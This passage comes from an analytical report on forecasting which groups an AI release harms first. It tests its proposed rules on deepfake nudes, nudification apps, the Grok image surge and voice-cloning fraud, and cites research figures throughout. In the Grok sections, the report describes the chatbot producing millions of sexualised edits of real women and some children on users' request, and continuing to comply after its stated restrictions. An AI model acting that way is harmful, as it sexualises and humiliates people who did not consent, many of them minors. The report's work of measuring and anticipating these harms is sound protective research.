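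$$1{,}500{,}000 \times (0.001 \times 0.4) \times 6 = 3{,}600.$$

This corresponds to 600 girls, or one in 2,500. The final figure has no meaningful unit, so it is useful only for comparing groups scored on the same scale. Severity describes what happens to a victim, so it should not include a harm weight, which reflects a decision to count one group's harm more heavily.

The chance of success has to cover everything an offender does to one target, not a single request. An offender who tries five different wordings, each with an independent 10% chance of success, succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. A filter that blocks 90% of requests, and so appears to cut the success rate from 40% to 10%, would therefore achieve nothing against offenders this persistent.

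The formula gives an average, which doesn't show how harm clusters. The 600 girls could have been harmed in 600 separate cases, or in 20 cases that each involved one boy making images of 30 classmates. If the harm is clustered, the total would vary much more from one release to the next, so a forecaster should give a wider range.

For a chatbot, $a_g$ becomes the chance that a user receives a harmful reply, and $b_g$ the chance that the reply harms them. The arithmetic is the same, but exposure depends largely on the user's own habits, not on an offender's choice of whom to reach.

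### Four rules

The theories suggest four rules that a developer could apply before a release.

**A new tool first harms the people who were targeted with the previous similar tool.** Offenders already have methods and an audience, so they can use a better tool at once. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn et al., 2025) gives some support to this. It draws on interviews with ten perpetrators and fifteen victims in Australia, and found similarities with other forms of sexual violence that involve technology. The rule is weakest when a tool greatly reduces the effort that abuse takes. If a fake takes twenty hours to make, offenders will mostly choose people whom a large audience wants to see, but a fake that takes twenty seconds is worth making for an audience of five. A steep fall in effort should therefore spread harm from famous people to private ones, and the previous tool's victims would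 be a poor guide to who is harmed next.

**People are harmed early if many photos or recordings of them are available, or if they use a tool for many hours.** The first group is easier to find and copy, and the second spends more time exposed to a faulty system. The number of photos or recordings should matter less as tools improve. Once a tool needs one photo instead of hundreds, it can depict nearly everyone, and extra photos matter only because they make a person easier to notice.

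**People with a motivated adversary are harmed early.** An adversary is someone with a reason to harm that person or group in particular, such as a former partner, a bullying classmate or a political opponent. Ekblom distinguishes instrumental crimes, which are a means to something else, from expressive ones, which are ends in themselves. A fraudster with a cloned voice wants money and will move to another family if the first one hangs up, but someone taking revenge on a former partner is unlikely to accept a substitute. Safeguards will therefore probably divert fraud more easily than revenge. Flynn et al. stress that motives for sexual deepfakes are diverse, so a list of adversaries should also include people without a grudge.

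**Harm lasts longest where recourse is weakest.** Recourse means a realistic way to get an image removed, money returned or a false story corrected. This rule concerns how long harm lasts, while the other three concern who is harmed first. Wisner and colleagues observe that people who struggle to rebuild after one disaster become more vulnerable to the next. Similarly, a victim who cannot get a fake removed may be harassed again as new people find it. Much of this will happen after the 90 days, so a developer has to follow the same victims for longer to test the rule.

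### A separate rule for users

The users most at risk from a conversational system should be those who use it heavily, were already vulnerable and have nobody to contradict it. This hypothesis is drawn by analogy from the theories above, none of which was developed for chatbots.

People who use a new tool heavily have more chances to be harmed early. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes badly enough to harm the user. Someone who has ten conversations a day has 900 in the first 90 days, and a chance of harm of $1 - 0.9999^{900}$, or 8.6%. Someone who has nine conversations in that time has a chance of 0.09%. The true gap could be larger if long use weakens judgment, or smaller if experienced users learn to spot mistakes.

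A bad reply does more harm to a user who is already vulnerable. It may also be more likely, since an unwell user can steer the conversation towards dangerous subjects. The last part of the rule keeps the idea of a guardian, such as a friend who can challenge a false belief before the user acts on it. A user who talks only to the chatbot lacks this protection.

People may also spend all night with a chatbot because they are already in distress, in which case a limit on hours would help them less than the correlation between heavy use and harm suggests. A forecaster can still use that correlation to predict who will be harmed, but a developer who wants to prevent the harm has to find out whether the distress or the heavy use came first.

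### What would refute the rules

With this many rules, at least one will fit almost any victim. If actresses are harmed first, the explanation can be that many photos of them were available. If schoolgirls are, it can be that they had adversaries in the classroom, and if company executives are, that fraudsters had already impersonated them by email. If each of four rules applied to a random third of all groups, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would fit any given group would be $1 - (2/3)^4$, or about 80%.

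The underlying theories have the same weakness. Wisner and colleagues write that they use "vulnerable" to mean "those who are more at risk", which makes it true by definition that vulnerable people suffer more. Clarke's attributes have less of this weakness when researchers can measure them without knowing what thieves took, as they can with an item's weight or price. The rules need similar measurements, made before the release. Otherwise hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it has happened, will make the rules look better than they are.

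| Rule | What to record before release | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous tool | The earlier tool, and the groups it harmed at the highest rates | Those groups have no higher rate of harm from the new tool than other groups |
| Plentiful material | Number of public photos, minutes of public speech or hours of use | Among people of the same age and sex, those with a lot of material are harmed no more often than those with little |
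| Motivated adversary | Groups that somebody has a known reason to target | Groups not on the list are harmed at the same rate |
| Weak recourse | Each group's access to removal, refunds and legal help | Similar harms end just as soon for groups with poor access |
| Users | Hours of use, earlier illness or isolation, and regular contact with other people | Harmed users do not differ from other users on these measures |

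If harmed users differ from unharmed users in their hours of use but not in their contact with other people, a forecaster should keep the part of the user rule about hours and drop the part about contact. The rules can also conflict, as when a much cheaper tool makes private individuals practical targets, so the forecaster has to write down in advance which rule takes precedence.

Even good rules will miss uses that nobody has imagined. Ekblom describes a borough where burglaries rose within weeks after it introduced wheeled rubbish bins, because burglars climbed on the bins to get over garden walls and hid stolen goods in them. Past patterns are a poor guide to such surprises, and a list of earlier victims would not have helped the borough predict this one.

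A rule that passes these tests also has to be more accurate than simpler forecasts, such as assuming that everyone faces the same risk or that women face more risk than men.

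## Altered images and the people they depict

People have been faking photographs for more than 160 years, which gives the rules their longest test.

### Scissors, paste and the Kodak

In the 1860s William Mumler, a photographer in Boston and later New York, sold portraits in which a pale figure hovered near the sitter. Many of his customers were grieving and recognised the figure as a dead relative. New York prosecuted Mumler for fraud in 1869, but the judge let him go because the prosecution had not proved its case. Mumler harmed his customers by deceiving them. They had chosen to sit for his camera, and grief made them easy to convince, so they have more in common with a chatbot's vulnerable users than with the women depicted in fake nudes.

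According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*, the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock arrested an amateur photographer in 1888 for selling pictures that joined women's heads to other women's naked bodies. The historian Jessica Lake seems to describe the same case in *In the 19th century, a man was busted for pasting photos*, but she calls the photographer, 30-year-old Le Grange Brown, a professional. Brown had taken portraits of hundreds of young society women at social events, and was accused of showing and selling the altered versions in New York saloons.

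George Eastman launched the Kodak camera that same year, but it did not cause the harm to Brown's victims. Brown needed scissors, paste and a stock of portraits, none of which depended on the Kodak, and his arrest may have come before the launch. The Kodak changed who could take a picture, because customers pressed a button and posted the camera back to the factory for developing. By 1905 the company had sold 1.2 million of them. Men used the new cameras to photograph women who had refused or had not noticed. Lake notes that in 1889 the New York Times described pretty girls as the "natural prey" of amateur photographers.

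Congress reacted to a much more famous victim, the First Lady, Frances Cleveland, whose picture advertisers were using to sell everything from cosmetics to ashtrays. In March 1888, the history site Bunk recounts, the congressman John Robert Thomas introduced "A Bill to Protect Ladies", which would have stopped advertisers from using women's likenesses without permission. Photographers fought it, and it failed. Abigail Roberson, a teenager with no public role, later found her face on a bag of flour. The flour company had put up 25,000 copies of the advertisement around her home town. She sued and lost in 1902, when New York's highest court held that the common law contained no right to privacy. After a public outcry, the state passed a law in 1903 that required written consent, but only for advertising and trade.

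People continued to make money from fake nudes. Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos* lists a gang arrested in Chicago in 1891 for selling fake nudes of society women and another that used "indecent trick photographs" for blackmail in 1905. But other fakes prompted the bill that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced in July 1912, which threatened makers of fraudulent photographs with up to six months in jail. Shops in Washington had been selling tourists fake pictures of themselves beside President Taft, and a man wanted for people trafficking had used one to win his victims' trust. Lodge had also reportedly found a picture of himself with a stranger. Supporters did not mention the fake nudes, and the Senate never voted on the bill.

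This early record fits two of the rules. Brown's victims were women whose portraits he already had, and the legal response came when a prominent person was depicted, which left private women with little recourse. A forecaster who followed the politicians' worries about a First Lady, a president and a senator could have been badly wrong about who would be harmed.

### From actresses to classmates

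In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of well-known actresses. The harm began with the method's release, since the first public examples were abusive. Reddit closed the forum in 2018, and its members moved to a new site, MrDeepFakes, which later held 43,000 videos.

Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, found that of the 1,942 people who appeared most often on that site, 95.3% were women and more than half were actors. The detection company Deeptrace reported in 2019 that 96% of deepfakes were non-consensual pornography and that 99% of those showed women, according to Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024). Öhman (2025), in *Who Are the Targets of Deepfakes?*, considers Deeptrace's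 method questionable, partly because its software identified people from names in web addresses. When Öhman checked videos by hand, many had no names attached or the wrong ones.

Actresses are famous, but there are also many hours of clear footage of their faces, and early face-swapping needed a lot of material. The security company Sophos reported that one service Deeptrace found asked for 250 photos of the target and took two days. Fame and footage usually go together, so it is hard to know which mattered more. Han and colleagues found a rare case with one but not the other, in which 38 Guatemalan newscasters with little or no social media following appeared in more than 300 videos. The newscasters were on camera every day, which supports the idea that plentiful footage made people targets. The evidence is weaker because two users who specialised in Latin American targets posted all of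 those videos.

MrDeepFakes claimed to allow only deepfakes of celebrities, who needed, for example, at least 100,000 Instagram followers. Of the people whom Han and colleagues looked up, 271 (14%) fell far below the site's thresholds, and 29 had no online presence that the researchers could find. On sites that share image models, many models tagged "celebrity" also do not seem to depict public figures, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). Private people were already among the victims while researchers were still describing sexual deepfakes as a problem for the famous.

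The victims changed because altered images became easier to make. In June 2019 the makers of an app called DeepNude offered to remove the clothes from a photo of any woman. They withdrew the app within days, saying they had greatly underestimated the demand, but similar services soon replaced it. By early 2024 Bellingcat had counted tens of millions of visits to four of these services over four months. Tools that needed hundreds of photos gave way to ones that needed about twenty, and then only one.

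In September 2023, parents in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, learned that local boys had made fake nudes of more than twenty girls, some as young as 11. Similar cases followed at schools in the United States and elsewhere. The Almendralejo case came to light more than four years after DeepNude's release. Earlier school cases probably went unreported, which would make the real lag shorter, but a 90-day window starting at DeepNude's release would almost certainly have included no documented cases of students targeting classmates.

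The best evidence on where this led comes from 4chan, an anonymous message board where users ask strangers to make sexual images of people they choose. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports on 24,105 such images and videos collected over 41 days in early 2026. Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of them, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Requests for non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one.

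The jump from 4.7% to 55.8% overstates the change, because MrDeepFakes at least officially banned private targets and 4chan's board does not. Cui and colleagues also relied on a language model to recognise celebrities, and it was right for 88 of 100 test images. Still, they explain convincingly why earlier researchers had missed private victims. Pictures of a famous woman spread from thread to thread (one celebrity appeared in 38), but those of a private woman rarely leave the thread where someone asked for them. Each private victim therefore appears in only a few items, and no single case attracts notice.

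This also means that private victims make up a larger share of the people depicted than of the items. About 10,660 of the items showed celebrities, and Cui and colleagues identified 2,700 different celebrities, an average of about four items each. If each private victim appeared in two items, which is only an assumption, there would be about 6,700 private victims, or 71% of the people depicted.

### Eleven days of Grok

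Grok combined a single-photo editor with a huge audience. On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. Between that day and January 8, Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images, according to Conger and colleagues, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On January 14, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

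The case gives two lags, because the editor had two releases:

| Release | First documented harm | Lag | People depicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swap software, late 2017 | The first public examples | None | Famous actresses |
| DeepNude, June 2019 | Its intended use | None | Women in any photo |
| Grok edits on request, about April 2025 | Early May 2025 | About a month | Women on X |
| Grok's "Edit Image" button, December 23–24, 2025 | By December 31 | About a week at most | Actresses and ordinary women on X |

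All four lags are well under 90 days. The shorter lag after the button fits Clarke's suggestion that criminals learn faster when a product refines an existing one. But users had already spent months finding out what Grok would do, so the button's lag partly reflects practice with the older feature.

### Three million or 1.8 million

Two organisations tried to measure the surge. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the raw counts: 12,995 were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. Scaling up gives about 3 million sexualised images and

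$$\frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4.6 \text{ million} \approx 23{,}000$$

images of children.

Conger and colleagues at the New York Times covered the nine days from December 31. They used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 images posted between January 1 and January 7, and people checked a selection of the results. The team concluded that at least 41% of 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

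The two estimates differ by 1.2 million mainly because the teams were measuring different things. The Center's two extra days explain very little of the gap, since they added only about 200,000 images of any kind. Chance explains even less. With a sample of 20,000, the random error in the Center's 65% is about two-thirds of a percentage point either way, or some 30,000 images. The random error is proportionally much larger for images of children, because that estimate rests on 101 pictures. Allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

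Most of the gap probably comes from whom each team counted. The Times counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children. According to an article from The Independent on Newswav, the Center put the number of images of women at almost two million, close to the Times's 1.8 million. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images, mostly from the last week of December, and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Of these people, 81% appeared to be women. If that percentage held for the Center's 3 million images, about 2.4 million would show women, and the rest of the gap would come from what each team considered sexual.

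The Center counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This broad definition includes a picture Musk shared of himself in a bikini and a holiday snapshot of someone in swimwear that a user asked Grok to brighten.

Neither total measures non-consensual intimate imagery. The Center did not see the users' requests or the original photos, so it could not tell which images were edits of real pictures, whether the originals were already sexual, or whether the people in them had agreed. The OECD entry nevertheless describes all 3 million as non-consensual. To get from the Center's figure to a count of abusive images, a researcher would need two more numbers:

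$$\text{Abusive images} = 3 \text{ million} \times r \times c,$$

where $r$ is the share that show real people and $c$ is the share of those made without consent. If $r$ were 80% and $c$ were 75%, both invented figures, the result would be 1.8 million. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, whose sample of about 500 posts was reported by The Guardian. Nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors. But these were posts that the researcher had collected from users prompting Grok, and the proportion may not apply to the millions of images.

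The figures for children are even harder to compare. AI Forensics estimated that 2% of all images showed people who looked 18 or younger, four times the Center's 0.5%. Its count included 18-year-olds and pictures that were not sexual, while the Center counted only sexualised images of people who were clearly under 18. A forecast of "more than 50,000 images of children" could have been right or wrong depending on which definition the judge used.

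These are all counts of images. Nobody knows how many people appear in the 3 million images, so the share and rate for any group cannot be calculated for the weeks when most of the harm took place.

### Who appeared after the restrictions

A later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), comes closer to counting people. It sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026, after both restrictions and mostly within the initial window that opened with the button. It then analysed about 50,000 of them in which Grok had made an image. A language model flagged 2,643 of these as suspicious, and a person checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In each confirmed case, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied.

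The 65% and 3% figures rest on different criteria, so they don't show that the restrictions cut abuse by that much. The Center counted any picture of someone in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and have no comparable figure from before January. Fontana and colleagues were also stricter about consent, though they could judge it only from users' wording. Users wrote as though the picture showed themselves in 57 cases and wrote about someone else in the other 1,469.

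Feminine-presenting people made up 80.9% of those depicted, almost exactly the proportion in AI Forensics' count. The researchers also sorted the people depicted by public role:

| Role | Share of people depicted |
|---|---|
| Content creators | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 22.7% |
| Others | 16.7% |
| Adult content creators | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 5.3% |

These shares are rough estimates. The model that assigned the roles was right only 52% of the time, and human annotators often disagreed about whether someone was a private individual or a content creator. A person who appeared in several conversations was also counted several times. Fontana and colleagues think they probably undercounted private people.

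Even so, people with some public role make up about 60% of this list, whereas most of the people depicted on 4chan are private. Clarke's point about disposability may explain this, since Grok posted its pictures to a public audience. On 4chan, a user can ask for a picture of a colleague whom no other reader has heard of and still get what they want. The two research groups defined fame differently, and a recognition model with 52% accuracy provides only weak evidence, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

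Nine of the 839 users were responsible for a fifth of the 1,526 cases of abuse, or about 34 cases each. When so few people account for so many cases, their personal obsessions can change which names appear on the list.

### Lawsuits and new laws

The legal response began within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and lifted the blocks within a few weeks. The European Commission also opened a formal investigation of X in January. By early March, Irish police had 244 investigations into images made with Grok, about half of them involving child sexual abuse material.

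In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI. Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that someone had used photos from a school yearbook and a homecoming dance to make sexual images of one of them. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that xAI itself sued a user in July, accusing him of using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

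Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23 under consumer protection law over what the company told the public about its safeguards (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and argues that restricting the tool to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Both cases were unresolved on December 2 (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

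Most laws written for this kind of abuse are recent. The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. During the Grok surge, Britain announced that it would bring into force a law against creating them. In Canada, members of Parliament extended a bill to cover "nearly nude" images but voted down a proposal to include transparent swimwear and people covered in blood or bruises. The vote matters because many of the images users asked Grok for were revealing but not fully nude. Of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 42% involved removing clothes or adding nudity and 60% involved making clothes more revealing, with many involving both.

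There is little sign so far that these laws deter people from making the images. Fontana and colleagues cite *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) as finding that a new American regulation did not reduce activity on three forums.

### Victims whom the public counts miss

Researchers collected only public material from X. Their samples would never include an image that a pupil makes in an app and sends to six friends, so surveys are the main way to count the victims of such images.

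In March 2025 the child-safety organisation Thorn reported that 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been the target of deepfake nudes. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, calculates that this is roughly a million teenagers. Even a tenth of that, 100,000 people in one country, would be more than four times the number of images of children that the Center estimated for Grok worldwide. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the survey covers any time in a teenager's life and the Center covered 11 days, but it still suggests that most of the harm to teenagers happens out of public view.

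In a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, 2.2% said they had been depicted in deepfake pornography. The rate in the survey of teenagers was almost three times as high, but this is only weak evidence that teenagers face a greater risk, because the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions.

Self-reports miss the many victims who never learn that an image exists, which lowers the figures. Careless answers raise them, and can raise them a lot when the harm is rare. If 2% of teenagers who had never been targeted ticked the wrong box, the true rate behind Thorn's 6% would be about 4%. The headline figures also don't give separate rates for girls and boys at each age, which forecasters need most. School cases such as Almendralejo suggest that girls face a much higher rate of sexual humiliation by classmates than boys do, but news stories can't show how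 much higher.

### Men and boys

Masculine-presenting people made up 19.1% of those depicted in the study by Fontana and colleagues. Donald Trump was the third most frequent named target, with 20 conversations, behind Billie Eilish and Sydney Sweeney with 28 each, and Musk was also among the most frequent. An image of a president in a bunny costume is often meant as mockery and may be less harmful than one made to frighten a schoolgirl, but both count equally in these figures.

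Öhman found the strongest apparent exception. Men were 89% of the people depicted in videos labelled as deepfakes on YouTube and 72% on TikTok. But both platforms ban nudity, and most of the videos were jokes or displays of skill that used the faces of actors and politicians, so they are weak evidence about who is harmed. On Civitai, a site where users share image models and offer rewards for new ones, women outnumbered men even in requests for deepfakes that were not openly sexual. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 289 requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men, and more than 90% of the requests for women were not openly sexual.

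Extortion is a more serious exception. The FBI warned in June 2023 that criminals were turning ordinary photos from social media into fake nudes and threatening to publish them. It has described the typical victim of sexual extortion for money as a boy between 14 and 17. In most such cases, the criminal tricks the boy into sending a real picture. Generating a fake picture removes that step, so any boy with a public photo becomes a possible victim. The counts from X and 4chan would not include these cases, because the criminal sends the image privately to the boy.

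A forecast for an image tool should therefore consider each motive separately. Girls and women will be most of the victims of images made to arouse or humiliate, but teenage boys may well be most of the victims of images made to extort money. A single forecast of "girls under 18" would leave out the boys.

### How well the rules did

Anyone who forecast in 1888, 2017 or 2025 that sexual fakes would mostly show women would have been right, but the size of the gap was harder to predict. A developer that relied on Deeptrace's 2019 count would have expected about 1% of the people depicted to be men, whereas the figure in the Grok study was about 19%.

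The rule that a new tool first harms the previous tool's victims is less useful than it seems. It holds for the move from face-swap forums to Grok, where the victims were again the same kinds of actresses and singers. For nudification apps, it would have predicted celebrity victims and missed the girls in Almendralejo. The rule's exception, that harm spreads to private people when a new tool takes far less effort to use, fits what happened. But these cases were already well known, so the fit is much weaker evidence than a forecast made in 2018 would have been.

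Having many public images mattered most when tools needed hundreds of photos, and it explains the case of the Guatemalan newscasters better than fame does. It now helps much less in predicting who will be depicted. Almost every pupil has a yearbook photo, so counting pictures would not have singled out the teenager in Tennessee. A proper test of the rule would compare women of the same age who have many public photos with those who have few, which none of these researchers did.

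The school cases and the blackmailers of 1905 both fit the rule about motivated adversaries. But image counts record what users asked for, not how they knew the person in the picture. Researchers could fill this gap by surveying victims about who made the image, if they know.

The best evidence on recourse comes from a 2024 audit of X that Fontana and colleagues describe. In three weeks, X removed none of the images the auditors reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed those they reported as copyright violations. A woman usually owns the copyright to her selfie, while a girl usually doesn't own the copyright to her school portrait. If that difference carries over to altered pictures, the girl's images will stay up longer, but nobody has yet measured how long images stay up for different groups.

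Whether famous or private people were harmed first depends on what "first" means. The earliest documented victims of face-swapping were famous. Actresses and ordinary women appear in the same early reports about Grok's button. Altered images on 4chan in 2026 depicted private people more often, while those Grok posted on X more often depicted people with some public role.

Celebrities are still depicted at a much higher rate than private people. Cui and colleagues counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform as a celebrity. If 50 million people worldwide meet this definition and 5 billion other people have photos online, the 2,700 celebrities depicted on 4chan would be about 1 in 18,500. Even if each of the roughly 13,400 other items showed a different private person, the rate for private people would be about 1 in 370,000, or a twentieth as high.

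Who is harmed first by the next image editor will probably depend on where its pictures go. If the tool posts them to a public feed, many of the early victims will be people with an audience. If it returns them privately, the victims will more often be users' classmates, colleagues and former partners, and the developer will find it much harder to learn that they have been harmed.

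## Cloned voices, the people imitated and the people deceived

A fraudulent phone call in a cloned voice can have two victims, the person whose voice it copies and the person who answers, because the call fails unless somebody believes it. A fake nude, by contrast, can harm the woman it shows even if nobody believes it is real.

### What a clone requires

Text-to-speech software reads text aloud in a stock voice, while a cloning system uses a recording of a particular person to read it in that person's voice. In 2024, Hutiri and colleagues still described most neural speech systems as limited to one speaker and one language, though newer models could already produce many voices. Cloning services let people copy a voice cheaply, anonymously and without technical knowledge.

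One such service, from the generated-speech company ElevenLabs, costs as little as $5 a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The researchers needed only two short recordings of each speaker to make their own clones. Some estimates of the minimum are lower. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio gave an 85% match to the original voice, and the Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) puts the requirement at a few seconds. Fraudsters may need more audio in practice, because an 85% match does not show that a mother would mistake the clone for her son.

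As voice cloning tools need shorter recordings, the group of people they can imitate widens from actors, singers and politicians to almost anyone who has posted a video. Image editors that need only a single photo widen the group of possible targets in the same way.

### From company bosses to voters

In 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm paid fraudsters about €200,000 after hearing what sounded like his boss on the phone. The Hong Kong branch manager of a Japanese company paid $35 million in a similar fraud, which Forbes reported in October 2021. Both cases are among the 35 incidents that Hutiri and colleagues collected. In each, the fraudsters copied one person's voice to deceive another, and the company lost the money. They targeted people who could authorise large payments, which makes sense if a convincing clone takes a lot of work.

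Voice actors had disputes with companies rather than fraudsters. In 2021 Beverly Standing sued TikTok, whose users could make a synthetic version of her voice read out anything they typed. Greg Marston signed a contract in 2005 without realising that it permitted unlimited use of his voice in AI. He later found websites selling a clone of his voice that they had bought from IBM.

This kind of harm can begin before release, when a company trains a model on the recordings, so a 90-day window that opens at release may miss part of it. It should also be unusually easy to forecast, because a company that licenses recordings could list the speakers by name from its contracts, whereas a developer normally has no records of the people its tool can imitate.

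In January 2023 ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning tool to the public. Users of the message board 4chan cloned celebrities' voices and had the clones read violent, racist, homophobic and transphobic material. Trolls also cloned the voices of voice actors, had the clones read the actors' home addresses and posted the recordings online. Like women depicted in fake nudes, these victims could be harmed even if nobody mistook the fake for the real person.

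That spring, news outlets reported calls from fraudsters pretending to be relatives. In Newfoundland, Canada, fraudsters posing as grandchildren who had just been in an accident took money from older people in eight cases. An elderly couple in Regina, in western Canada, nearly paid a caller who told a similar story. In the United States, a caller claimed to have kidnapped a woman's daughter and demanded a ransom. Hutiri and colleagues recorded psychological distress in that case but no financial loss, so a count of money lost would omit the mother.

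It is hard to know how many of these calls used AI. Fraudsters posed as grandchildren long before they could clone a voice, and a frightened grandparent cannot easily tell a clone from an accomplice who cries convincingly. In its headline, the Regina newspaper called the case it reported only a "possible" AI voice scam.

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Many forecasters had expected this kind of election deception. According to Barrington and colleagues, the political consultant Steven Kramer was behind the call, and Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, produced the audio with ElevenLabs for $150. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million and the telecommunications company that transmitted the calls $1 million. The number of voters who received the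 call is known only roughly, and it doesn't show how many believed it or stayed home.

Cheap cloning added new kinds of victims, but it didn't make companies less attractive targets, and fraud against them continued. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) mentions a $25 million theft in which criminals used a fake video call.

### Who was harmed first by cloned voices

If "first" means the earliest documented case, the group harmed first depends on which release the count starts from. The earliest of the 35 incidents is the 2019 energy firm fraud, in which fraudsters imitated a company boss to deceive a chief executive. The early cases after ElevenLabs' public release involve celebrities and voice actors. A forecaster extrapolating from the 2019 fraud would have expected more executives.

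The incident collection gives only a rough idea of which groups had the largest share of incidents. The person imitated was a musician, actor, narrator or voice actor in at least 14 incidents, a politician in five, and in three a relative of the person deceived. In eight incidents, somebody mistook a generated voice for a real one or otherwise felt misled by it. Fraudsters obtained money in only three, according to Hutiri and colleagues' one-line summaries.

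One of those three entries covers all eight Newfoundland frauds, while one unauthorised song in a rapper's cloned voice has its own entry. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how many people lost money, and they aren't limited to the 90 days after any release. The OECD's incident monitor recorded a sharp rise in voice-related incidents from March 2023, within 90 days of ElevenLabs' release, though the rise may partly reflect journalists' interest.

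Voice actors probably had the highest rate of being imitated. They or audiobook narrators appear in seven of the 35 incidents, though they are a tiny part of the population. Their recordings are long, clean and easy to obtain, and companies have a commercial reason to copy them. Nobody has counted the voice actors whose voices a company or a stranger has cloned, so this is a judgment and not a measured rate.

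Four incidents involved people who had died, including the actor Robin Williams, whose daughter Zelda objected to a recreation of his voice. Anonymous users also made videos in which murdered children appeared to describe their own deaths. The relatives suffered even though nobody had imitated or deceived them, and like the victims of swatting, they fall outside the three positions.

### Were older people the main victims?

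People usually expect cloned voices to hurt mainly older people. The Senate Aging Committee describes seniors as highly susceptible to AI scams and gives the example of Sharon Brightwell, an 82-year-old in Florida. She got a call from what sounded like her daughter, crying after a car accident, and gave more than $15,000 in cash to a courier who came to her home. She learned the call was a fraud when she spoke to her daughter.

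Examples like this show that the harm is real, but not how it is distributed. The best available count is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The centre first counted complaints that mention AI in 2025, two years after ElevenLabs' release, so the figures cannot show who was harmed in the first 90 days after the release.

| Complaints in 2025 | All ages | Aged 60 or over | Share aged 60 or over |
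|---|---|---|---|
| All online crime, complaints | 1,008,597 | 201,266 | 20% |
| All online crime, losses | $20.9 billion | $7.7 billion | 37% |
| Mentioning AI, complaints | 22,364 | 3,143 | 14% |
| Mentioning AI, losses | $893 million | $352 million | 39% |

The expectation is wrong when measured by the number of complaints. People aged 60 or over filed a smaller share of the AI complaints than of all complaints. They also complained about AI less often per person than younger people, since they make up nearly a quarter of Americans.

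It is closer to right when harm is measured in money. Older complainants lost an average of about $112,000, four times the $28,000 average for other complainants. But their 39% share of AI losses is close to their 37% share of all online crime losses, which fits the rule that a new tool first harms the previous tool's victims. However, a forecaster who used the previous year's split would have guessed too low. The Senate Aging Committee puts older people's losses in 2024 at $4.8 billion, about 29% of that year's $16.6 billion total.

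Three problems could make the 14% too low. About 22% of all complainants gave no age. If the same proportion of AI complainants left it out, older people would make up about 18% of those whose age is known. Older victims may also be less willing to complain. If they were half as likely as other victims to complain, their true rate of harm would be about the same as everyone else's. Finally, a complaint enters the AI count only if it contains some sign of AI, and older victims may be worse at noticing one. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise how much AI was involved.

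### Most of the money did not go to fake relatives

The FBI figures are a poor measure of voice cloning because they cover AI of every kind and give no separate total for cloned voices. Fraudsters also use AI to write emails, invent online profiles and make videos. The count includes 1,764 complaints of extortion and 763 of harassment or stalking, and around 40% of the AI complaints do not appear under any specific type of crime.

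Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71% of the AI losses. Criminals use AI to hold thousands of text conversations at once and to make fake videos and voices of celebrities appearing to recommend an investment. The Senate Aging Committee describes Steve Beauchamp, an 82-year-old man who lost more than $690,000 after seeing a fake video of Elon Musk.

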